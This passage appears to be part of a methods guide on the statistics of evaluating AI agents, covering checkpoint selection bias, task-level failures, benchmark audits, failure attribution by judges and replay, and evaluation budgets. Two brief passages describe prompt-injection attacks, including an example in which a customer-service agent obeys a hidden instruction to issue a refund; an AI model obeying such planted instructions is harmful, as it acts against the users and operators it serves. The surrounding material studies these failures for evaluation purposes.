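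The same issue arises when an evaluator chooses among checkpoints from one run. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, each run produces one checkpoint in each of five rounds. The agent sees scores on one set of questions in five subjects, and the final results come from separate questions it never sees. The trained models answer questions in a single attempt instead of acting in episodes, but selection works the same way. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, the average improvement over the starting model depends on how the checkpoint is chosen.

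| Choice of checkpoint | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Last round | 1.0 points |
| Best round on the questions the agent could see | 2.3 points |
| Best round for each subject, chosen on the final questions | 4.1 points |

The middle row is a fair result because the round was chosen on one set of questions and measured on another. No single checkpoint achieved the result in the last row, as Wang and colleagues say. Across all the agents they tested, the best round for a subject beat the selected round by 2.0 points on average and by up to 6.9. These figures compare rounds within a run, so they don't measure the spread between training seeds.

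Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to having to hand over one checkpoint for all five subjects. Part of it must be luck. If five checkpoints were equally good and each score had an evaluation error of 2 points, the best of the five would beat one chosen in advance by about 2.3 points. They also report that the selected round wasn't the best in 43 of 45 combinations of model, agent and subject. But if all five rounds were equally good, the selected one would still come first in a given subject only about a fifth of the time.

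Evaluators can avoid this bias by fixing the choice before they see any test results. *MLToolBench* evaluated the final checkpoint of every run and reported all the results. If the final checkpoint is likely to be poor, for example because training collapsed, evaluators can use a separate set of episodes to choose which checkpoint to keep. The report on A should state whether the evaluator chose its checkpoint or seed after seeing the results of the 20 episodes. If so, the 70% is probably too high even as an estimate for A itself.

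## Deciding whether failures belong to particular tasks

A task singled out for its low score will look harder than it is, for the same reason that the best checkpoint looks too good when it is chosen after seeing the scores. In the invented log, agent A succeeded in 1 of 5 episodes on task 4 and in 13 of 15 on the other tasks. The one success shows that A can do task 4, unless the scorer accepted a wrong answer. A may still do worse on task 4 than on the others, but a test of that must account for the reader having picked task 4 because its score was the lowest.

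### The worst of four tasks

Suppose the reader named task 4 before seeing any results. Fisher's test then applies directly. If A's 14 successes had fallen at random among the 20 episodes, the probability that task 4 received at most one of them would be

(C(6, 5) + 14 × C(6, 4))/C(20, 5) = 216/15,504 = 0.014.

But a reader who looks for the lowest score in the log would have picked any of the four tasks if it had scored 1 of 5. The probability that at least one task does this badly is therefore 4 × 0.014 = 0.056. This Bonferroni correction is usually a little too strict, but it is exact here because A had only six failures, so two tasks can't both have four.

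If all four tasks were equally hard, the lowest-scoring one would still show two successes or fewer about half the time, and it would average 49%. In new episodes, the same task would average 70%. This is *regression to the mean*. An extreme score is partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. A developer who rewrote A's instructions after seeing the log and then tried task 4 again could easily credit the new instructions with a 21-point gain that would have happened anyway.

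The problem grows with the number of tasks. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on each of 100 tasks, with five episodes per task, will succeed at most once on about three of them. The Bonferroni threshold for 100 tasks is 0.0005. Such an agent has a 0.0024 probability of failing all five episodes of a given task, so no single task could be significant even with five failures. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag tasks with five failures only if there were at least five such tasks.

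### Pooling the task scores

Tasks nearly always differ somewhat in difficulty, so it is often more useful to estimate A's success rate on task 4 than to test whether all tasks are equally hard. The observed 20% is probably too low, because task 4 had the lowest score of the four. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each task's score towards the average. Hierarchical models do this automatically, and a reader can do it by hand with a Beta prior.

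The prior's mean is A's overall success rate of 0.7. Its strength, measured in imaginary episodes, follows from the correlation of 0.375 between episodes on the same task: 1/0.375 − 1 = 1.67. The prior therefore adds 1.17 successes and 0.5 failures to each task, and the estimate is

(successes + 1.17)/(5 + 1.67).

| Task | Observed | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 80% | 77.5% |
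| 4 | 20% | 32.5% |

Every score moves a quarter of the way towards 70%, and would move less with more episodes per task. The 95% credible interval for task 4 runs from about 6% to 69%, so A might fail this task almost every time or do about as well on it as it does on average.

The amount of pooling depends on the correlation, and four tasks are too few to estimate it well. The estimate for task 4 would be 23% with the correlation of 0.74 from the programming problems discussed earlier, and 70% with a correlation of zero.

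Pooling also assumes that the reader knows nothing about task 4 that sets it apart. If all five episodes had failed because the task requires a program the evaluator forgot to install, the true success rate would be zero, but the pooled estimate would be 17.5%. The broken task would also distort the estimates for the other tasks by lowering the average they move towards. A reader who knows of such a fault should remove the task from the calculation and report it separately.

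### Other explanations for the failures

Even a real difference between tasks doesn't show that task 4 is too difficult for A. Several other causes produce the same pattern.

| Possible cause | How to check | What A's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rejects valid answers | Read the answers it rejected | One rejected answer on task 4, at step 10 |
| The task is unsolvable or ambiguous | Run a known correct solution; compare the instructions with the scorer | One success in five for both A and B |
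| An outage, rate limit or crash | Look for error messages and episodes without any actions | Nothing recorded |
| The step limit is too tight | Rerun with a higher limit | Three truncations, and a success at step 46 of 50 |
| The order of the episodes | Compare start times | Nothing recorded |

For task 4, the step limit is the first thing to check. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, had run out of time. When they gave some of the agents up to 32 times the original limit, timeouts almost disappeared for most of them, leaving failures that more time couldn't fix. Rerunning task 4 with a limit of, say, 200 steps would show whether the agent fails because it runs out of steps.

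Memory limits can also make one task look hard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench task that requires fitting a statistical model. Some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, and under a tight memory limit the system stopped them before they wrote any of the solution. Models that wrote the mathematics from scratch didn't have this problem.

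When Anthropic varied the memory and processor limits for the whole benchmark, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits. Tripling the resources removed most of these errors but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. So an error message in the log is not proof that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

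*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) removes infrastructure failures, such as exhausted credit or a sandbox that has stopped working, before it compares repeated attempts. This is sensible if the agent didn't cause the failure, but if it crashed the sandbox by using too much memory, removing the episode would hide a weakness in the agent.

If all the episodes on one task run together, a temporary outage affects only that task. Running the episodes in random order spreads such problems across tasks. Order can also matter when tasks share a time limit. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes a competition in which agents attempt tasks one after another within 12 hours, so a slow agent loses the tasks at the end of the list, however easy they are.

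### How often benchmarks are wrong

Recent audits found faults in a fifth to a third of the tasks in widely used benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent changes a program and hidden tests check the result. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI investigators reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed them, five to each task, and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so incomplete that wrong solutions could pass. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks the filter didn't flag.

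Buchanan and colleagues found a similar share on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 28 of 89 tasks needed repair. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions did not match the scorer. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the task was released. Another problem, found in 29%, was with the environment or its resource limits. Some tasks had more than one fault.

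The broadest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, but its findings about individual tasks are less certain. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those designed for agents. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent also missed faults. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it fully identified only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently.

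Faults are probably more common among the tasks an agent fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the 500 software repair tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, namely those that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Few of the other 362 can have tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them consistently.

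A's single success doesn't rule out a fault in task 4. In one of the faulty tasks, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. An agent that happened to choose this name could pass, while an equally good solution under another name would fail. The scores on such a task look the same as those on a task the agent can do only occasionally.

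Checking individual verdicts gives a lower error rate. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every episode, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The audit put the share of wrong verdicts at 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of episodes, the scorer had rejected a successful result. For example, one scorer failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked to find. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. The audit included no episodes scored as successes, so it doesn't measure how often scorers accept wrong answers.

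The scorer wrongly rejected 5 of 23 episodes on one benchmark and none of 24 on another. A scorer that rejects a valid answer in one episode will probably reject it again in the next episode of the same task, so its mistakes tend to be concentrated in a few tasks instead of slightly lowering the score on all of them.

Repairing a task and rerunning the agents shows how much its fault affected their scores. Buchanan and colleagues evaluated 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench. Success rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the new scorers accepted solutions that the old ones had rejected. Those five accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. The other 23 repaired tasks changed less, and some scores fell because the new version was stricter. So finding a fault in task 4 would not be enough to explain A's failures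 there.

An evaluator can detect some faults in a task by submitting its reference solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, only 579 of 653 candidate tasks loaded properly and passed both checks. These checks can't reveal a scorer that accepts only one of several valid solutions. They can also miss an error in the reference solution if the scorer contains the same error. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists errors in reference solutions as one type of fault.

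Terminal-Bench's versioning rules are a practical guide to what to repeat after a repair. If only the scorer changed, evaluators can rescore the existing episodes. If the instructions, tools or resource limits changed, they have to run new episodes, because the agent might have acted differently.

### Confirming the difference on new episodes

Once the evaluator has ruled out the other explanations, new episodes can show whether task 4 is harder for A. If the scorer were broken, for example, new episodes would produce the same low score.

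1. Write down one hypothesis, the test and the number of episodes in advance. For example: "A succeeds less often on task 4 than on task 3."
2. Run new episodes on both tasks in random order, with new starting conditions.
3. Analyse only the new episodes.

Task 3 is the *control task*. If A's score falls on both tasks, something else has probably changed, such as the model server or the software around the agent. Task 1 would be a worse control because its perfect score is probably partly luck.

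Adding the original five episodes would bring back the bad luck that drew attention to task 4. If A succeeded in 7 of 10 new episodes, including the original five would reduce its score from 70% to 53%. With the new data alone, the usual threshold of 0.05 needs no correction, because you are testing only one hypothesis.

Regression to the mean also affects the number of episodes needed. If the true rates were the observed 20% and 80%, Fisher's test would need about 13 new episodes per task for 80% power. With the pooled estimates of 32.5% and 77.5%, which are more realistic, it would need about 22.

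Early leads often disappear in such a follow-up. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, three changes to a coding agent each looked like improvements at first, with leads of between 1.0 and 6.2 points. The researchers then gave every change a single follow-up test on fresh tasks, under a rule they had set beforehand. The first two lost 0.35 and 0.39 points. The third gained 4.10 points, but its p-value of 0.0405 was above the required 0.025, so none was confirmed, though the third may still have helped.

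### Tasks that always fail and tasks that sometimes fail

More attempts may help on a task that the agent solves occasionally, but not on one that it never solves. One genuine success is enough to show that the agent doesn't always fail a task, but no series of failures can prove that it does.

The calculation behind the rule of three also shows how many episodes give a 95% chance of at least one success.

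| True success rate | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Five failures in five episodes would therefore rule out only success rates of about one half or higher. Even eight attempts are often too few to show that an agent can't solve a task. An agent with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so the small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* may well be able to solve some of the 83 tasks it never solved.

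Whether a task counts as reliably solved also depends on the number of repeats. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls a task consistently solved if every repeat succeeds. A task that an agent completes 90% of the time would get this label 73% of the time with three repeats but only 35% with ten. A report that sorts tasks this way should state how many repeats it used.

With only one episode per task, a reader can't tell tasks the agent always fails from tasks it fails only sometimes. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which evaluates agents on everyday office work, the best agent attempted 94 tasks three times each. It solved 47 every time, 32 in some attempts and 15 in none. In an average pass, between 42% and 59% of its failures were therefore on tasks that it solved in another attempt. A reader who saw only one pass and concluded that the agent couldn't do any of the tasks it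 failed would have been wrong about roughly half of them.

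## Finding what caused a failed episode

Knowing that agent A fails task 4 more often than the others doesn't explain why any particular attempt failed. To find the reason, evaluators usually read the failed episodes, give each a label such as "never ran the tests", and count the labels. Suppose four of A's six failures get the same label. The Wilson interval for 4 of 6 is 30% to 90%, so the label might apply to a minority of A's failures in general or to nearly all of them.

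The count also leaves out A's 14 successes. If A never ran the tests in nine of those either, the label describes how A normally works and does little to explain why it fails. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a published example from MAST, a widely used list of 14 ways groups of agents fail. The list includes failures to verify work, which its creators report "appear frequently even in successful runs".

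If 4 of the 6 failures have the label, the difference is significant by Fisher's test only if at most 2 of the 14 successes also have it (p = 0.037 with 2, p = 0.12 with 3).

### Labelling episodes without knowing the outcome

A reader who knows that an episode failed will look for a mistake and usually find one, because long episodes contain many harmless mistakes. Labellers should therefore read all 20 episodes in random order, with the score hidden. The evaluator should also hide the last step if it reveals the result, for example by printing test results.

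Two people should also label the episodes separately. Suppose each of them applies a label to 6 of the 20 episodes, and they agree on 16: four where both apply it and 12 where neither does. That is 80% agreement, but two people who each labelled six episodes at random would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

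A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Percentage agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was used. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions a dataset in which labellers marked 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.84 if the three labels were equally common, but 0.68 if 80% of the steps were labelled correct and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels.

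High agreement shows that the labellers apply the same rule. They can still agree on a step that had no effect on the outcome.

### Reading the transcript

In most research on this problem, a person or a language model, called a *judge*, looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the episode succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives an example with several cooperating agents. One agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. Another overlooked a film in the table at step 16, which was the decisive error, and at step 19 the system reported five shared films instead of six.

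In 2025, researchers began measuring how well judges identify the cause of a failed episode. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

Newer models do better, particularly on short episodes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 5 directly. The model identified the right step in 50.8% of the automatically generated episodes, which average nine steps, and in 35.7% of the hand-crafted ones, which average 29. The second figure is 10 of 28 episodes, so its interval runs from 21% to 54%.

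The annotations in Who&When are judgments. Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), creates failures with a known origin by replaying the beginning of a successful episode exactly, introducing an error at one step and letting the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failures. Deng and colleagues tested eight methods on both collections. The results below are for the language model GLM-5.2, used either to read the whole transcript at once or as part of Deng and colleagues' own method. That method first maps how each step used the results of earlier ones.

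| Collection | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole transcript at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Whole transcript at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On Who&When Pro, the step figures cover 300 text episodes and the agent figures cover only 89 of them, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

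*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results on Who&When Pro. Judges that read the whole transcript at once named the right step in 21% to 33% of episodes, while picking a step at random was right in 26%. Judges that went through the transcript step by step were right in 60% to 64%. The two papers used different models, different selections of episodes and different rules for what counts as a correct answer, and any of these could explain the gap.

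Introduced errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning without seeing the task or any other step. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of episodes. In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops after the introduced error. Judges trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but when Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, those judges lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained judges lost at most nine.

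A high score on introduced errors is weak evidence that a judge can diagnose an agent's own mistakes. The model trained by Jin and colleagues named the right step in 91% of cases on Who&When Pro, but in only 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an even worse result on long, real episodes, where a GPT-4o judge came within two steps of the annotated error in 18% of 143 episodes and never named the exact step. That judge was an old model and saw only each step's name, status and attributes, so current models with the full transcript should do better.

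### Comparing failures with successes

Comparing failed and successful episodes can show which labels are more common in failures, but the behavior a label describes may not have caused them. Suppose every attempt at task 4 requires editing a configuration file, and no other task does. The label "edited a configuration file" would then appear in four of A's six failures and one of its 14 successes (p = 0.014). Because the label marks exactly the attempts at task 4, this difference can't show whether editing the file or something else about the task caused the failures.

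Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the same problem in a much larger dataset of attacks that hide harmful instructions in the material an agent reads. The dataset's creators had put the instructions in a response from an online service in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The share was almost the same, 84.9%, among the 9,199 episodes in which the attack worked, so it doesn't suggest that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show a difference in either direction.

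A fairer comparison is between repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting condition. If one attempt fails and another succeeds, the task can't explain the difference. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts usually diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. After that they differ in hundreds of ways, so even ten pairs of a failure and a success would leave many possible causes.

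### Restarting the agent from each step

An intervention changes one thing and lets the agent continue. Before changing anything, an evaluator can find out where the agent's chances fell. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for a coding agent. If hₜ is everything that happened up to step t, and B is the step limit, the *prefix value* is

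V(hₜ) = the probability that this agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ with B − t steps left.

V starts at the agent's success rate on the task and falls to zero by the end of a failed episode, so the drops along the way, minus any recoveries, add up to the initial success rate. If one step lowers V from an initial 60% to 15%, that step accounts for three quarters of the loss. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the *decisive step*. The *point of no return* is the first step from which they are 95% confident that V stays at or below 15%.

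They estimated V as follows.

1. Start a fresh copy of the task's computer environment and rerun the recorded commands in order. After each command, compare the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps. If anything else differs, discard the episode.
2. Give the agent the recorded messages up to the chosen step, add nothing, and let it continue with new random choices and the remaining steps.
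3. Run the task's own tests on the result, and repeat to estimate the probability of success.

They began by running eight continuations from each of a series of saved points, which were five steps apart at first and ten apart later. Where V fell by at least 25 points between two saved points, they narrowed down where the drop occurred, then increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. This took 15,576 continuations across 47 failed episodes, an average of 331 per episode.

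The 47 episodes come only from tasks that the agent sometimes solves. The agent attempted 150 software repairs eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues took failures from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times. On a task that the agent never solves, V is zero throughout, so it can't be used to find where an episode went wrong.

Four language models then judged the 47 failures and ten successful episodes, without knowing which were which. A person labelled 30 of the failures and the same ten successes. The last column compares the success rate just before each labelled step with the rate just after it. It covers all the steps that the models labelled in the failed episodes, but only 10 of the 23 that the person labelled.

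| Judge | "No mistake" in failed episodes | Mistake reported in successful episodes | No drop in V at the labelled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Person | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer in 52 of the 57 episodes, so Shen and colleagues treat them as near-duplicates. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed in only 21. Across the four models, V didn't drop at 66% of the labelled steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The models often chose the step where the agent stated or acted on a wrong idea, but V usually fell earlier, while the agent was still exploring. In one episode, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and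 its successes fell from 9 of 32 continuations to 0 of 32.

These figures probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. Most of the checks used 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, so if a step lowered the true chance of success from 30% to 20%, the check would show no drop about a third of the time. The decisive step is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step in only 28% of cases. In 30 of the 47 episodes, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, so asking for a single decisive step in those episodes may make little sense.

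The two methods also measure different things. V before a step already allows for the mistakes this agent usually makes next. If A always misreads a certain error message, V doesn't drop when A misreads it again, even though correcting the mistake might rescue the episode. A judge could be right to call the misreading a mistake.

The practical test was whether restarting at a given step helps. The *restart point* is the first step where starting over, with only the remaining steps available, has an estimated chance of success at least ten percentage points higher than continuing. On the recorded curves, restarting there raised expected success on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge labelled as the mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points, partly because judges also reported mistakes in episodes that were going to succeed. The comparison favours the restart point because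 it assumes that an evaluator using it never interrupts a successful episode.

Shen and colleagues then ran 240 real restarts. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, less than the predicted 45% but more than the 26% expected from continuing. This supports the measurements of V, but running agents this way would take a lot of compute, because finding the restart point took hundreds of continuations. With a smaller model as the agent, V again didn't drop at most of the labelled steps, and the estimated gain from restarting was only 5 points.

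### Replacing one action

A habitual mistake calls for a different intervention, in which the evaluator replaces the action with a better one. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this to evaluate judges on 62 failures in a simulated back office. A judge chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The judge's score is the difference between the two success rates:

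score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The second term is a placebo. It removes the successes that the agent would have achieved anyway on another try.

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A working repair counts even if it comes after the original mistake, so finding one is easier than naming one annotated step. Canale and Soulis also selected failures differently from Shen and colleagues. They kept only those that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts and rarely escaped by chance. Their results suggest that models reading a transcript can often propose a useful repair, even if they are unreliable at locating the cause.

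*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a more general set of interventions. At a chosen step, an evaluator can resample the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from then on. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then calls the refund tool. The aim is to trace the refund back to the decision to obey, which the agent made one step before the call.

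When the agent redraws an action, it also redraws everything after it, so redrawing an irrelevant early step can rescue the episode by changing a later, important decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference, the *point of commitment*. With few continuations, this rule tends to pick too early a step, because all the continuations from a later step can fail even when a rescue was still possible there.

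Suppose an episode fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one step and keeping the other mistake lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 points. If the other step has already been redrawn, the rate falls from 30% to 9%, an effect of 21 points. The *Shapley value* averages a step's effect over the orders in which the steps could be redrawn. Here it gives each step (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points, and the two add up to the total effect of 91.

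In a simulation with this structure, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Shah tested the method only on such artificial cases with known answers and demonstrated it with simulated tools, so how well it works on real agents is unknown.

### Checking that the restored state is the same

Every replay depends on restoring the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for reporting claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. The evaluator should freeze the environment at that point, change only the part of the history that supposedly caused the failure, and let the agent continue. The report should include a *replay certificate*, which measures how often an unchanged restored copy behaves like the original.

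Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why the measurement matters using a benchmark whose tools fail at random. At each of 24 points, they saved the state and restored five copies, with a fixed program choosing the actions in place of a language model. The copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, so comparing them only with each other would have revealed no fault. But they diverged from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so the copies encountered different tool failures from the original. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the live run.

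The fault didn't change the final score in any of these tests, and nobody has measured how much such faults affect a language model. How much the fault matters also depends on the evaluator's purpose. Reproducing one exact sequence of events requires the same random numbers, but estimating a probability of success requires new ones for each repeat, because five repeats with the same tool failures aren't five independent observations.

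Editing the transcript can create another mismatch. If A deleted a file by mistake and the evaluator removes the deletion from the transcript without restoring the file, A continues in a situation that could never have arisen. The evaluator should either also restore the file or restart from before the deletion.

### Is replay worth the trouble?

Replaying an episode enough times to produce a full curve is impractical for most evaluators. Even the less demanding version that Shen and colleagues simulated took 147 continuations and found the exact step only 16% of the time. But an evaluator who already suspects one cause doesn't need the whole curve, because ten continuations with a change and ten without it can detect a large effect. Reading the transcript remains the obvious way to choose what to change.

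The results apply only to the agent tested, A. Another agent may easily recover from a step that ruins A's chances. This is hardly a drawback for a developer trying to fix A, but the diagnosis may not hold for the next checkpoint. The results also depend on the step limit. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent its full 100 steps at every restart, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of ten episodes.

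Replay is often impossible, which is the strongest objection to it. An agent may have sent emails, used a website that has since changed, or run on a model that its provider has withdrawn. Even for software repair tasks run in isolated containers, Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 episodes. When replay is impossible, an evaluator can sometimes rerun the whole task with one change. Otherwise, the label should only describe what happened, such as "A didn't run the tests in four of six failures", without claiming a cause.

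### Cheap interventions for a small evaluation

For a log like A's, a few targeted changes are more practical than a curve for every failure.

| Suspected cause | Change | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The step limit was too low | Let the truncated episode continue past step 50 | The recorded truncation |
| A lacked a piece of information | Supply it just before A needed it | An irrelevant message of similar length |
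| A tool returned a wrong result | Replace that result with the correct one | The original result |
| A made a bad decision | Replace that action | The original action |

If A didn't know the limit, the first change needs no new control, because the recorded episode already shows what happened at step 50. If the evaluator has to rerun the task from the beginning, some repeats should keep the old limit as a control.

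Testing the other changes also requires repeated runs without the change, since A might succeed on a second try anyway. If A's true success rate on task 4 is 20%, a developer who makes a useless change and tries again up to three times has a 49% chance of seeing a success. At the pooled estimate of 32.5%, the chance is 69%. Canale and Soulis cite one dataset of more persistent failures, where rerunning without guidance fixed 6.9% of them.

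Ten repeats of each version are enough to detect only a large effect. If two of the unchanged repeats succeed and eight of the changed ones do, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02. If only seven of the changed ones succeed, p rises to 0.07. Because all the repeats are of one episode, they can show what would have made that attempt succeed, but not how many of A's other failures have the same cause.

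The change should also be small, because a hint that contains the solution would make almost any episode succeed, whatever caused the original failure. To prevent this, Canale and Soulis allow only one replacement action and delete any explanation attached to it. An evaluator who supplies missing information can similarly limit it to a fact that A could have found itself.

Sometimes the repeats without the change are the most informative. If A succeeds in six of ten repeats with the change and six of ten without it, the suspected cause probably made little difference. The original failure may have been bad luck after the restart point, and the developer would do better to make A more consistent than to correct that one step.

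## Choosing the next episodes and reporting the result

An evaluator with money left after A's 20 episodes could repeat the same tasks, add new ones or train a second checkpoint. Each choice reduces a different part of the uncertainty. Suppose R training runs produce one checkpoint each, and all the checkpoints attempt the same g tasks, for N episodes in total. As an estimate of the method's success rate on similar new tasks, the average score has a variance of roughly

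τ²/R + b/g + w/N,

where τ² is the variance between training runs, b the variance between tasks and w the variance within a task.

The formula leaves out the *interaction* between training runs and tasks. One checkpoint may happen to learn something that helps on task 2, while another learns something that helps on task 3. If these strengths and weaknesses have a variance of i, they add a fourth term, i/(R × g). We can't estimate i from a single run, because A's between-task variance of 0.09 combines differences in task difficulty with A's own strengths and weaknesses.

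### One budget, three ways to spend it

Suppose the evaluator can afford 60 more episodes, and a training run costs as much as 40 episodes. That budget would buy 15 more repeats of each task, 12 new tasks with five episodes each, or a second checkpoint tested for 20 episodes on the original tasks. The table gives the standard error in percentage points, based on A's variances (b = 0.09, w = 0.15) and an assumed τ of 5 points.

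| Question | Now | More repeats | More tasks | Second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on these four tasks | 8.7 | **4.3** | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| A on similar new tasks | 17.3 | 15.6 | **8.7** | 17.3 |
| The method on these four tasks | 10.0 | **6.6** | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| The same, if i is 0.03 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 13.2 | **9.4** |
| The method on similar new tasks | 18.0 | 16.4 | **10.0** | 16.6 |

Adding tasks is the best choice for any claim about new tasks, even a claim about the method, because the small number of tasks, four, is the weakest part of this log. For a claim about the method's performance on these four tasks, the best choice depends on quantities that can't be obtained from the log. If there is no interaction, a second run is better only if τ is above 6.1 points, which is larger than the spreads measured so far for language-model agents. But if a third of the 0.09 comes from interaction,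 a second run is better even if τ is 5 points. A second run is also the only option that gives any information about τ.

Spreading the 60 episodes over 60 new tasks would reduce the second row's standard error further, to 6.4 points, but someone has to write and check those tasks. If a new task costs as much as c episodes, the best number of episodes per task is √(c × w/b). With A's variances and c = 10, that is about four episodes per task. To compare A with B, the evaluator also has to run B's episodes on every new task, which adds to the cost.

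### Adding episodes until p falls below 0.05

A has six wins and one loss against B, which gives p = 0.125. Two more wins without a loss would lower p to 0.039, so an evaluator may be tempted to keep running pairs and test again after each one.

Suppose the two agents are equally good. An evaluator who runs McNemar's test once, after the agents have disagreed on 20 pairs, has a 4.1% chance of a false positive. Testing after every disagreement and stopping as soon as p is below 0.05 raises that chance to 10.7% by the same point. An evaluator who decides to continue after seeing the six wins and one loss has a 38% chance of reaching significance within the next 13 disagreements, or about 37 more pairs at the log's rate of disagreement. An evaluator who keeps testing with no limit on the number of episodes is certain to get a significant result eventually.

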